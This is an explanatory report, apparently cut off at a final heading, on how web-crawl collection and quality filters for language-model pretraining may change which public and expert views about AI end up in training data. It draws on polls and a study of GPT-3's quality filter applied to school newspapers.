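# Whose views about AI survive web-text quality filtering before pretraining

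## How web text is collected and filtered before training

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by processing a very large body of writing. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Developers then use worked examples and feedback to turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT, a stage called post-training.

Most pretraining text comes from public web pages, and developers discard most of the pages they collect. Much of what they discard is junk, such as menus, spam and duplicate product listings, but the filtering rules also remove sincere writing, including some about AI. If the rules favor some kinds of pages, and the people who write those pages think differently about AI from other writers, then filtering shifts the balance of opinion that a model learns from.

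Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, define every selection method as a utility function, which assigns each text a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to set how many copies of the text to include. Filtering either removes a text (zero copies) or keeps it (one copy), while mixing allows any whole number of copies, so a favoured text can appear several times.

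### From crawl to corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a small Californian non-profit has built since 2008 and distributes for free. Albalak and colleagues estimate that it held about 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by three to five billion a month. Baack (*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, 2024) found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 used some filtered version of Common Crawl.

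Developers then put the archive through a similar series of steps. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) calls the core design of existing pipelines "largely homogeneous". The pipeline for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the easiest to follow because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many pages were lost at each stage, starting from 252.6 billion.

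The first step is text extraction. A crawler stores each page as code, and extraction software separates the writing from the menus and adverts around it. The choice of software greatly affects how much text is kept. From the same 10,000 archive files of a December 2025 crawl, Gowtham and colleagues got 54.6 billion tokens of English (a token is a word or a piece of one) with an extractor named Resiliparse and 35.5 billion with another, Trafilatura. Trafilatura, the stricter tool, produced the better model. The tool and its settings also determine whether the comments under an article count as writing or as clutter, so extraction can remove a reader's comment before any quality rule is applied.

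Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that the page is in English. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) keeps pages that score at least 0.65, as do the Olmo 3 and FLUX teams. *CuraWeb* (2026) uses a looser cut-off of 0.5. These classifiers make mistakes, including on informal English.

Heuristic filters are fixed rules that remove pages based on surface features. DeepMind researchers described the best-known set in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on the Gopher model. A page had to have between 50 and 100,000 words, with a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters. At least 80% of its words had to contain a letter, and it had to include at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Other rules removed pages that were almost entirely bullet points, had many trailing ellipses or repeated themselves. The researchers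 chose simple rules partly to limit bias. They also remarked that social media content "can variously lack context, coherence, or substance".

These thresholds are still in use. Penedo and colleagues kept Gopher's original values for FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens from the AI company Hugging Face. Gowtham's team ran Gopher's rules on the December 2025 crawl, and the word-count filter in NVIDIA's data-preparation software defaults to a minimum of 50 words and a maximum of 100,000.

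An older set of rules, from Google's C4 dataset, filters text by its sentences and punctuation. According to *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), these rules removed every line without a closing punctuation mark and every page with fewer than three sentences. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one at a time, the punctuation rule gave the biggest single improvement on their chosen benchmark, but it also removed around 30% of the tokens. They left it out and kept the others, including one that removes any page containing a curly bracket, usually a sign of computer code. They then added three rules, which remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if duplicated lines hold at least 10% of its characters. Together, these three rules removed about 22% of the remaining tokens.

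They arrived at those numbers by comparing two versions of an old crawl, one of which had trained better models, and looking for statistics on which the two differed. This gave 16 candidate rules. They trained a small model on the output of each rule and kept the three that most improved the average score on a set of benchmarks, which cover subjects like school science and common sense. So text counts as "quality" here if a model trained on it does better on those tests. None of the tests would detect the loss of a range of opinion. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, identify the definition of quality filters as one of the places where developers' own values enter a model, often unstated.

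Blocklists are a cruder filter. Some pipelines use a list of web addresses to remove pornography and spam sites, which removed under 1% of Olmo 3's pages. Some also drop any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, reports adding a classifier for sensitive content.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text, cuts far more. In *CuraWeb*, removing exact copies alone reduced the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The Olmo 3 team also removed near-copies, using a target of 80% overlap, and kept the most recently crawled version.

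A quality classifier is a small trained model that scores each page on either its resemblance to texts that developers have picked as good or how educational it seems. FineWeb-Edu, the best-known dataset filtered for educational value, includes only the FineWeb pages that score at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, which reduces FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Emami Gohari and colleagues estimate that filtering with a single classifier typically removes around 90% of the data. Developers can also reuse another team's threshold. The developers of *OPEN-1B* (2026), a model from this September, used FineWeb-Edu and another classifier-filtered dataset as is, and did no quality filtering beyond the same minimum score of 3.

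Mixing is the last step. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers of quality. They discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and allowed pages in the best tier to appear up to seven times. They also searched for the mix of topics that gave the best benchmark results, which raised science, technology and software development well above their natural share of the web. An explanation of how chatbots work would probably fall under one of those favoured topics, while a complaint about losing shifts to a chatbot might fall under jobs, politics or social life. This is a guess, since nobody has published the figures for writing about AI, but it illustrates how mixing can reduce some kinds of text to a smaller share of the training data even when no filter removes them.

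Heuristic and language filters cut Olmo 3's pool from 252.6 billion web pages to 38.7 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original. Limits on length removed more pages than any other rule, 103.4 billion, or about 40% of the original pool. That figure is not a count of individual remarks, because the pool holds repeated captures of the same addresses, many short pages have no real text, and some of the removed pages were too long rather than too short. The counts don't show how much of the removed text expressed opinions.

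### Who is missing before any filter runs

Many people have views about AI but never write them online, and others write only where crawlers do not go, such as group chats, apps and sites that require a login. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the idea of the archive containing the whole web is "absolutely not true". The archive is not a representative sample either. Its crawler gives priority to domains that many other sites link to, which puts small communities at a disadvantage, and English is heavily overrepresented. Facebook blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages, so the archive misses a large amount of ordinary conversation.

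Websites have increasingly blocked crawlers since 2023. A site can post a file named robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but studies in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked these files across the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. They found that 10.6% of the sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler entirely and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's, while 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Among the top thousand sites, a quarter blocked OpenAI's crawler.

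Blocking rates vary with a site's political leaning and factual reliability. Of 3,668 news outlets that a media-rating site had graded, 34.2% blocked OpenAI's crawler. The rate was 58.0% among outlets rated politically neutral, 19.6% among left-leaning ones and 4.1% among right-leaning ones. It was 55.4% among outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% among those rated low. On a separate measure, based on whether Democrats or Republicans share a site's links, the political gap was smaller, with 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience blocking, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites on either side. There was no such gap for Common Crawl's crawler in September 2022.

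Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked for effects of blocking in the datasets. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They do not claim that blocking caused the rise, and other changes in the web could have contributed. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages where the domain now blocks Common Crawl, yet the share of FineWeb that scores as educational rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Counting only robots.txt rules may also understate how much text is restricted. They cite earlier work that also counted sites' written terms of service and found restrictions on 45% of C4, compared with 5% under robots.txt alone.

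Quality filters affect only the text that the crawler has collected. Suppose, with invented figures, that forum posts make up 20% of everything people write about AI, 10% of what the crawler collects and 2% of the finished corpus. The filters account for the fall from 10% to 2%. The fall from 20% to 10% happens before filtering and would remain if developers switched off every filter. The right measure of a filter is therefore its retention rate, the share of a given kind of text in the crawl that the filter keeps.

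Blocking and filtering may even skew a corpus in opposite directions. Blocking removes much careful, edited journalism, which is the kind of prose most filters keep. Comparing a finished corpus with an opinion poll would show only their combined effect.

### A comment and an explainer

Two invented texts show what the heuristic rules do in practice. One is a comment of exactly 40 words:

> honestly my boss keeps saying AI will help us but they already cut two people from my shift and the chatbot gets orders wrong all day, nobody asked us, we just clean up after it and hope we're not next

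The other text is a 900-word explainer from a technology site on how chatbots work, with twelve paragraphs under five short headings. Suppose each text reaches the filters as a separate page.

| Rule | Comment | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 words (Gopher) | Fails, with 40 | Passes |
| Mean word length of 3 to 10 characters (Gopher) | Passes, at 4.0 | Passes |
| At least two of eight common words (Gopher) | Passes, on "and" and "the" | Passes |
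| At least three sentences (C4) | Fails, with one | Passes |
| More than 12% of lines end in punctuation (FineWeb) | Fails, with none | Passes, with 12 lines of 17 |
| Under 67% of lines shorter than 30 characters (FineWeb) | Passes, as one long line | Passes, with 5 short lines of 17 |
| No curly bracket (C4, FineWeb) | Passes | Fails if it shows a snippet of code |

The comment fails three rules, any one of which is enough to remove it. It would also fail a rule in Olmo 3's pipeline that requires at least five sentences. Ten more words would get it past Gopher's minimum, but it would still fail the other rules. The explainer is at risk from the rules in the table only because of incidental details in its content. It could also be missing because its host is on a blocklist, it duplicates a page the developers have already kept, or the site blocked the crawler.

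Emami Gohari and colleagues include a readability score in their pipeline that depends heavily on punctuation. It adds the number of words to the number of very short words (three characters or fewer) and divides the total by the number of sentences. A lower score means the text is easier to read. The comment has 40 words, 17 of them very short, in one sentence, so it scores 57. Splitting it into four sentences without changing a word lowers the score to about 14.

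Comments rarely have a page to themselves, though, so whether one survives depends on the rest of the page. A forum thread of sixty comments might have some 2,400 words, well above the minimum length. But if the extractor keeps a username, a date and the word "Reply" with every comment, three lines in four are shorter than 30 characters, and FineWeb's rule removes the whole thread. The thread would also fail the punctuation rule unless about half of the comments ended with a full stop. An extractor that strips those extra lines might save the thread. A comment beneath a long news article might also survive because the article gets the page through the filters.

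Rules that keep or reject whole pages discard a lot of this sort of material. Gowtham and colleagues found that adding the standard page-level rules to a basic pipeline cut the surviving text from 42.4 billion tokens to 23.4 billion. They then applied some of the filtering line by line, deleting bad lines and keeping the rest, and ended with 27.2 billion tokens and a better model. But their pipeline still rejects any page that loses more than 5% of its tokens to this cleaning, so it could discard a thread with a lot of clutter.

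The rules in the table apply regardless of the commenter's mood, so a cheerful 40-word comment without a full stop fails the same ones as an unhappy comment of the same form. If these rules change the balance of opinion about AI, they do so indirectly, because people with different opinions tend to write different kinds of pages.

### From filters to opinions

The case that filtering alters which views of AI a model learns, and that anyone should care, needs five things to be true:

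1. Filters select on style, format and topic.
2. Style, format and topic go with who the author is.
3. Authors of different kinds differ in their views of AI.
4. The mix of training text shapes what a model says.
5. What a model says matters when people use it to speak for the public, for instance to predict the answers to a survey.

Developers have worried for years about what quality filters remove. DeepMind's researchers decided against training a classifier on a reference corpus, a set of texts, such as Wikipedia, that the classifier learns to treat as good. *Scaling Language Models* explains that they avoided this because it "could inadvertently erase certain dialects, sociolects and writing styles".

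No published study seems to have measured the whole chain, or even how filters affect which views about AI survive. To measure the effect of filters, researchers could use ordinary methods: take a large sample of crawled pages about AI, label each by type of author and attitude, run the public filters over them and count what is left. Until someone does this, the conclusion depends on separate studies of individual steps, and is less certain if the evidence for any step is weak.

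A little arithmetic shows how the first three steps depend on each other. Let r(k) be the retention rate for pages of format k, and p(k | v) the share of texts expressing view v that people write in that format. If a filter treats all pages of one format alike, the retention rate for the view is

R(v) = Σₖ p(k | v) · r(k)

In another example with invented numbers, a filter keeps 2% of comments and 10% of articles. People who are worried about AI put 70% of their writing into comments and the rest into articles, while hopeful people split theirs evenly. The filter then keeps 4.4% of the worried text and 6% of the hopeful text. If both groups began with equal amounts of text, the worried share falls from 50% to about 42%. This shift is noticeable but much smaller than the fivefold gap in survival rates between comments and articles that produced it. It disappears if comments and articles survive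 at the same rate, or if both groups divide their writing in the same way. The calculation also assumes that the filter treats comments alike whatever they say about AI, which is safe for a filter based on word count but less safe for one based on a list of banned words.

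## What the public and AI experts think about AI

Opinion polls measure how much groups differ in their views of AI, though they don't record who writes what online. The more the groups differ, the more a filter that favours one of them could change the mix of views in the pretraining data.

### Experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison. It draws on two surveys by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which covered 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups differed widely on most questions about benefits and jobs, but agreed on some of the risks.

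| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
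| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

A corpus that leaned toward experts would probably contain fewer complaints about lost jobs and lost human contact, but about as much worry about false information. The gap between experts and the public also depends on how AI is used. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents Pew's figures by topic. For medical care, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected a positive effect. For elections, 11% of experts and 9% of the public did. Experts were sometimes more pessimistic than the public. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

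Pew drew its experts from a list it compiled of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, on subjects ranging from engineering to policy and ethics. This definition of an expert suits a question about web text because people who write or speak about AI professionally probably produce many of the papers and explainers that pass quality filters. But the expert sample is weaker than the public one, because Pew weighted the public's answers to match the US population and had no equivalent figures for experts. The expert results therefore describe only those who replied.

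Those experts were also divided by gender and workplace. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. So a filter that kept academic papers and dropped company blogs would retain different opinions from one that did the reverse, even if both kept the same amount of expert writing.

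People outside the profession who know a lot about AI may have views similar to the experts'. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews earlier research in which familiarity with AI was mostly associated with more favourable views. In one study it cites, graduate students in computing and analytics were more positive than the general public. If the same is true of hobbyists who write tutorials, a filter that favours technical pages would also favour optimists.

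### How opinion has moved

Since then, though, Americans have become more familiar with AI and less keen on it. In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30 used chatbots more than older adults and were the most pessimistic age group about AI's effect on society. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The share of Americans who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, and the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% between 2025 and 2026.

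Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited. Most of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after the release of ChatGPT. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. According to the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), the question's wording changed slightly after 2021, but the December 2022 survey used the current wording and got almost the same answers as in 2021.

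The timing matters because developers often pool crawls from several years. If most of a corpus's writing about AI dated from before 2023, the corpus would probably be more hopeful than the public is now, regardless of filtering. The current size of the gap between experts and the public is also uncertain because Pew's expert figures date from 2024.

### Views about training on web text

Experts and the public also disagree about whether developers should use people's writing for training. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. They report that 90% of the public and 64% of the practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without consent, while 4% of the public and 31% of the practitioners were in favour. But they asked about publicly available data in general,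 with social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples, so some people may have been thinking of their own posts.

The sample is small and far from random. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a website for finding survey participants. Most respondents were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and a proper margin can't be calculated for volunteers.

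As in Pew's results, practitioners were more positive than the public, but both groups were more negative than Pew's. Among practitioners, 33% had a favourable view of AI's long-term effect on society and 51% had an unfavourable one. Among the public, 10% were favourable and 77% unfavourable. Across the two studies, the evidence that experts are optimistic is weaker than the evidence that they are less pessimistic than the public.

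People who object to AI training have a reason to block crawlers or post only where a login is required. It is plausible but untested that enough of them do this to make their objections rarer in crawled text than in the population, even before any quality filtering.

### Differences between countries

All these figures come from the United States or from mostly European volunteers. Elsewhere the picture can be quite different. The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly survey, which covered 32 countries in 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos (2026) also gives regional averages for how products and services that use AI make people feel:

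| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

Respondents in Asia-Pacific countries were about as nervous as Europeans, but more of them were excited. A corpus that lost their writing would therefore lose a lot of enthusiasm, but the proportion of anxious text would not necessarily rise.

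Regional averages hide large differences between countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* found that 62% of people in Britain were nervous and 29% excited, which makes the country look more like North America than like the rest of Europe. Asia is not uniformly relaxed either. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country in the survey. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos covered in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

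Online polls in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the population. Stanford HAI gives this warning about a different survey, of 48,340 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Differences between countries in that survey remained after controls for age and education. This sampling bias may matter less than usual for the study of web text, because educated city-dwellers probably write a large share of the web pages in poorer countries.

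Researchers also know less about opinion outside the West. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 28.3% concerned the United States, 8.4% China and 5.6% India.

### Two tilts in opposite directions

A tilt toward experts should make a corpus more favourable to AI, while a tilt toward the West should make it less favourable. Both could easily occur in the same corpus. Much of the Western tilt arises before quality filtering, because English is overrepresented in Common Crawl and many pipelines then discard pages in other languages. An English-language filter removes an Indonesian page that is enthusiastic about AI, however well written it is. The expert tilt would come later, if quality filters are more likely to keep the formats that experts use.

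An example with invented shares shows why the net direction is hard to guess. Suppose that 60% of the public in hopeful countries are hopeful about AI, along with 20% of the Western public and 55% of Western experts, and that each group's writing reflects its opinions. (The example leaves out experts elsewhere, whom Pew didn't survey.) Two corpora then favour Western and expert writing to different degrees:

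| Share of text from | All writing | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public in hopeful countries | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Western public | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Western experts | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| **Hopeful share of the text** | **42%** | **38%** | **45%** |

Corpus A ends up less hopeful than the original writing and Corpus B more hopeful, although both overrepresent experts and lose most of the text from hopeful countries. A third corpus could match the original 42% while containing very little of the same people's writing. To predict whether filtering would make a real corpus more or less hopeful, researchers would need to know how strongly it favors experts and disfavors hopeful countries in text about AI, and nobody seems to have measured either.

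### How news, videos and forums describe AI

People who post about AI may also differ from the people who answer polls about it. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared what different channels published about using language models in health. They collected 21,773 English-language items from December 2022 to December 2024: news articles, press releases about research, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. They scored emotional tone with software that counts positive and negative words, and used a language model to label the risks each item mentioned.

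The news was the most negative of the five channels, though its average tone was neutral. YouTube and TikTok were the most positive. Reddit was close to neutral on average but had the widest range. News articles also mentioned risks much more often than Reddit and TikTok users did. Of these articles, 78.9% mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as invented facts, and 61.5% mentioned risks to individuals, such as overreliance on a chatbot's advice. Only 6.2% of Reddit posts and 3.3% of TikTok videos mentioned that language models might damage human relationships in health care.

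On this subject, a filter that favoured news articles over forum posts would probably make the corpus more cautious about AI. Pew's comparison of experts and the public would suggest the opposite. The two findings are compatible because journalists are not AI experts and usually try to cover a technology's dangers as well as its promise. Many of the people who post about asking ChatGPT for health advice have chosen to use it, whereas a poll also includes the half of Americans who don't use chatbots. A filter's effect therefore depends partly on whether it favours professional writing or expert opinion.

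Health may be a special case. Biały and colleagues found across many studies that people tend to welcome AI that helps doctors and to be warier of AI that replaces human judgement or monitors them, so posts about layoffs or surveillance might show a different pattern. The data also stop at the end of 2024, and the labels for risk matched human judgements only moderately well. Most importantly for filtering, Zhou and colleagues studied only the Reddit posts that start discussions, not the replies. The median post had 297 words, far above the 50-word minimum common in heuristic filters. Short replies, which such filters are more likely to remove, might be angrier or more cheerful than those posts.

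The channels differed in subject as well as in tone. About 31% of Reddit posts were about chatbots as a form of therapy, and 21% were about chatbots as emotional companions. News articles and press releases focused more on clinical uses such as diagnosis. A filter that removed the Reddit posts and kept the news might change the average tone only a little, but it would remove much of the first-hand writing about loneliness and therapy.

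### Direction, reasons, intensity and wording

A count of positive and negative texts would miss a loss of that kind because it records only whether someone is for or against AI. The person's reasons, strength of feeling and choice of words can disappear even if their position is preserved.

Many people have both positive and negative views about AI. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. They found that 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. A filter that kept only these people's enthusiastic posts, or only their worried ones, would misrepresent them.

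Poll results also depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. Enock and Margetts asked about the benefits of chatbots and found 77% of their British sample enthusiastic, while Ipsos asked about the feelings that AI products provoke and found only 29% of Britons excited. Enock and Margetts also used an online panel in which 93% had tried a chatbot and 59% had a degree. American polls vary for similar reasons. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer, while 39% saw more harm. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll that asked about people's day-to-day lives, 55% expected more harm than good, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

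Measuring how strongly people feel about AI requires questions about intensity. In a 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Someone who considers AI extremely risky and someone who is mildly uneasy might both tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited. Online, only the first might swear, and a filter for offensive words would then remove the stronger opinion and keep the weaker one.

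A newspaper might summarize the 40-word comment by the worker whose boss had cut two people from the shift by writing that "restaurant staff say chatbots are adding to their workload". This keeps the comment's negative view and one of its reasons. An economist might write that "service workers hold negative attitudes toward automation", which keeps only the negative view. Both sentences omit the complaint that nobody asked the staff and the hope that they are "not next". A corpus with both sentences but without the comment would have the right number of negative views and lack most of what the worker wrote.

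Reports of opinion polls are long, well punctuated and factual, so quality filters should tend to keep them. A corpus could easily contain many reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, but very little that those Americans wrote themselves.

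## GPT-3's quality filter tested on school newspapers

Quality filters may score a report about people's opinions higher than the opinions themselves, but this is a guess until someone runs a filter on real opinion writing. The closest thing to such a test examined the filter behind GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Most developers now use other classifiers, but many of those use the same basic method.

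### How the filter worked

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, explains that Common Crawl had enough text to train the largest model without repetition, but that lightly filtered versions of it tended to be worse than curated collections. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained a classifier to find the pages that most resembled text they already trusted. That text consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. They trained the classifier to distinguish it from unfiltered Common Crawl pages.

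The classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. It multiplies the count of each word on a page by a weight and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ))

Here xⱼ is the count of word j, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. Training gives positive weights to words that point to the reference corpus and negative weights to words that point to ordinary web pages. A text's truth, originality and quality of argument affect its score only if they affect its choice of words.

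OpenAI did not use a fixed cut-off. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. With OpenAI's settings, a page with score s had this chance of survival:

P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

GPT-3's filter gave a page that scored 0.99 a 91% chance of being kept. The chance fell to 42% for a score of 0.9 and to less than 3% for a score of 0.5. Even a page that scored zero had a 0.2% chance.

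Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a loss of about 98.7% according to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021). *The Pile* (2021) describes a public dataset whose developers trained a similar classifier. OpenAI's setting would have kept 6% of their pages, and they chose a looser one that kept 24%.

The pages that passed the filter supplied 60% of GPT-3's training mix. The rest came from the same kinds of text the filter had used as its standard: an expanded WebText (22%), books (16%) and Wikipedia (3%). Training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, so both the filtering and the sampling favored writing like the reference texts.

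*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on the people who write and choose the texts that GPT-3's filter used as its standard of quality. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men and seldom live in rural areas. Reddit's users are mostly young and male, and more of them are liberal than conservative. In a public reconstruction of WebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the pages. The BBC and the Guardian supply the most, and technology news sites such as TechCrunch and Wired are also common. The standard therefore probably included a good deal of professional journalism about AI. It did not include the Reddit threads where people argued about those articles, because WebText collected only the linked pages.

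### Differences between schools

OpenAI did not release the filter, so Gururangan and colleagues built a copy from its published description. They trained it on 240 million words of reference text and 240 million words of Common Crawl. The copy distinguished the two with 92% accuracy on new text.

To find out whose writing the copy of GPT-3's filter scored highest, the researchers needed texts with known origins, which web pages rarely have. They chose the websites of American high-school newspapers because a school's address can be matched to census data on the surrounding area. They collected 910,000 articles from 2010 to 2019, from 1,410 schools across every state.

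The copy gave school articles lower scores than professional news. An article about Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. A chatty interview with a graduating student, who advised younger pupils to drink lots of coffee, scored 0.001. Under OpenAI's rule, the first would have had a 91% chance of being kept and the second about 0.2%.

The team then averaged each school's scores and ran a regression on the 968 schools with usable data. This estimates how the score changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. Here, a point is 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale.

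| Difference between schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County wholly rural rather than wholly urban | −6.9 points |
| All local adults have a degree rather than none | +5.9 points |
| Public rather than private | +1.5 points |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. One public school might have 250 students and be in a wholly rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $100,000. Another might have 2,000 students and be in a wholly urban county where 65% have degrees and the median home is worth $800,000. The regression puts the second school about 15 points higher.

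All the characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation in average score between schools (R² = 0.14). Gururangan and colleagues consider even this notable, because the classifier's only input was the articles' text. But a school's surroundings still predict its average score poorly, and they must predict the score of any one article even less well, since averaging hides the differences between articles from the same school.

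It is also hard to tell which characteristics matter. When Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote to their regression, a county 10 points more Republican had scores about 1 point lower, and the effects of rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant. Adding students' race also made the effect of home values non-significant. Adults' education level remained significant in every version.

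American teenagers wrote the articles, often with a teacher's help. The figures on education and wealth describe the adults who lived near each school, so a poor student at a school in a rich area counts as coming from a rich area. All the schools used the same website template, and the sample probably misses both the poorest and the richest schools.

Even if the same pattern held for adults, it would probably change the balance of views about AI only slightly. At typical scores, a 7-point gap makes the higher-scoring page about one and a half times as likely to survive. Suppose that 60% of rural writing about AI expresses worry, compared with 50% of urban writing, and that there are equal amounts of each. If the urban text survives one and a half times as often, the share expressing worry falls from 55% to 54%.

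### Opinion articles

How people write could matter more than where they live. Gururangan and colleagues ran a second regression on 10,000 opinion articles from the same newspapers, using features of the articles. Software sorted the vocabulary into ten topics, and the topic figures compare each one with an article about food. The table leaves out three topics, whose effects range from −4 to +6 points.

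| Feature of the article | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| About Donald Trump and elections | +34.6 points |
| About sport | +24.6 points |
| About people, women and media | +19.7 points |
| About music | +11.3 points |
| About students and classes | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| About holidays and dances | −5.6 points |
| Twice as long | +8.8 points |
| Contains a first- or second-person pronoun | −5.4 points |
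| Contains a third-person pronoun | +2.4 points (not significant) |

By these coefficients, an impersonal 800-word opinion piece on how chatbots will change entry-level work would score 23 points higher than a 200-word piece on the same topic whose writer uses "I" and describes their own job. The first piece is four times as long, and each doubling adds 8.8 points, for a total of 17.6. It also avoids the 5.4-point penalty for pronouns.

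OpenAI's rule for keeping pages would widen that difference. If the personal piece scored 0.40 and the article 0.63, their chances of being kept would be 1.5% and 5.9%, so the article would be about four times as likely to be kept. The 0.40 is invented, but the ratio stays between about three and six if the personal piece scores anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 and the article scores 0.23 higher.

Length accounts for about three quarters of the 23 points. An 800-word personal essay would outscore a 200-word impersonal notice by about 12 points. The filter therefore penalized short opinions more than personal ones. A long blog post about losing work to a chatbot would have had a better chance of passing than a one-paragraph post making the same complaint.

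An article's topic could widen the gap or reverse it. None of the ten topics is technology, and the articles all predate ChatGPT, so we don't know how the filter would have scored opinions about today's AI. An article about AI-generated election adverts would share much of its vocabulary with the highest-scoring topic, while a student's complaint about being falsely accused of using ChatGPT would share its vocabulary with the articles about students and classes, which score 35 points lower. If their scores differed in the same way, the filter would favour some concerns about AI over others, whatever the writer's overall attitude.

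These figures are averages, and individual articles vary a lot around them, since the features explain about a third of the variation in scores (R² = 0.34). They are also correlations. Deleting every "I" from an article might not raise its score by 5 points, because the pronoun may be a sign of a chattier style, and padding an article to twice its length might not add 9. Gururangan and colleagues chose these features after exploring the data, which makes a chance finding more likely, although effects as large as those for topic and length are unlikely to be flukes in 10,000 articles. The coefficients may not apply to a 40-word comment, which is much shorter than a typical newspaper article.

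### Comparisons with other standards of quality

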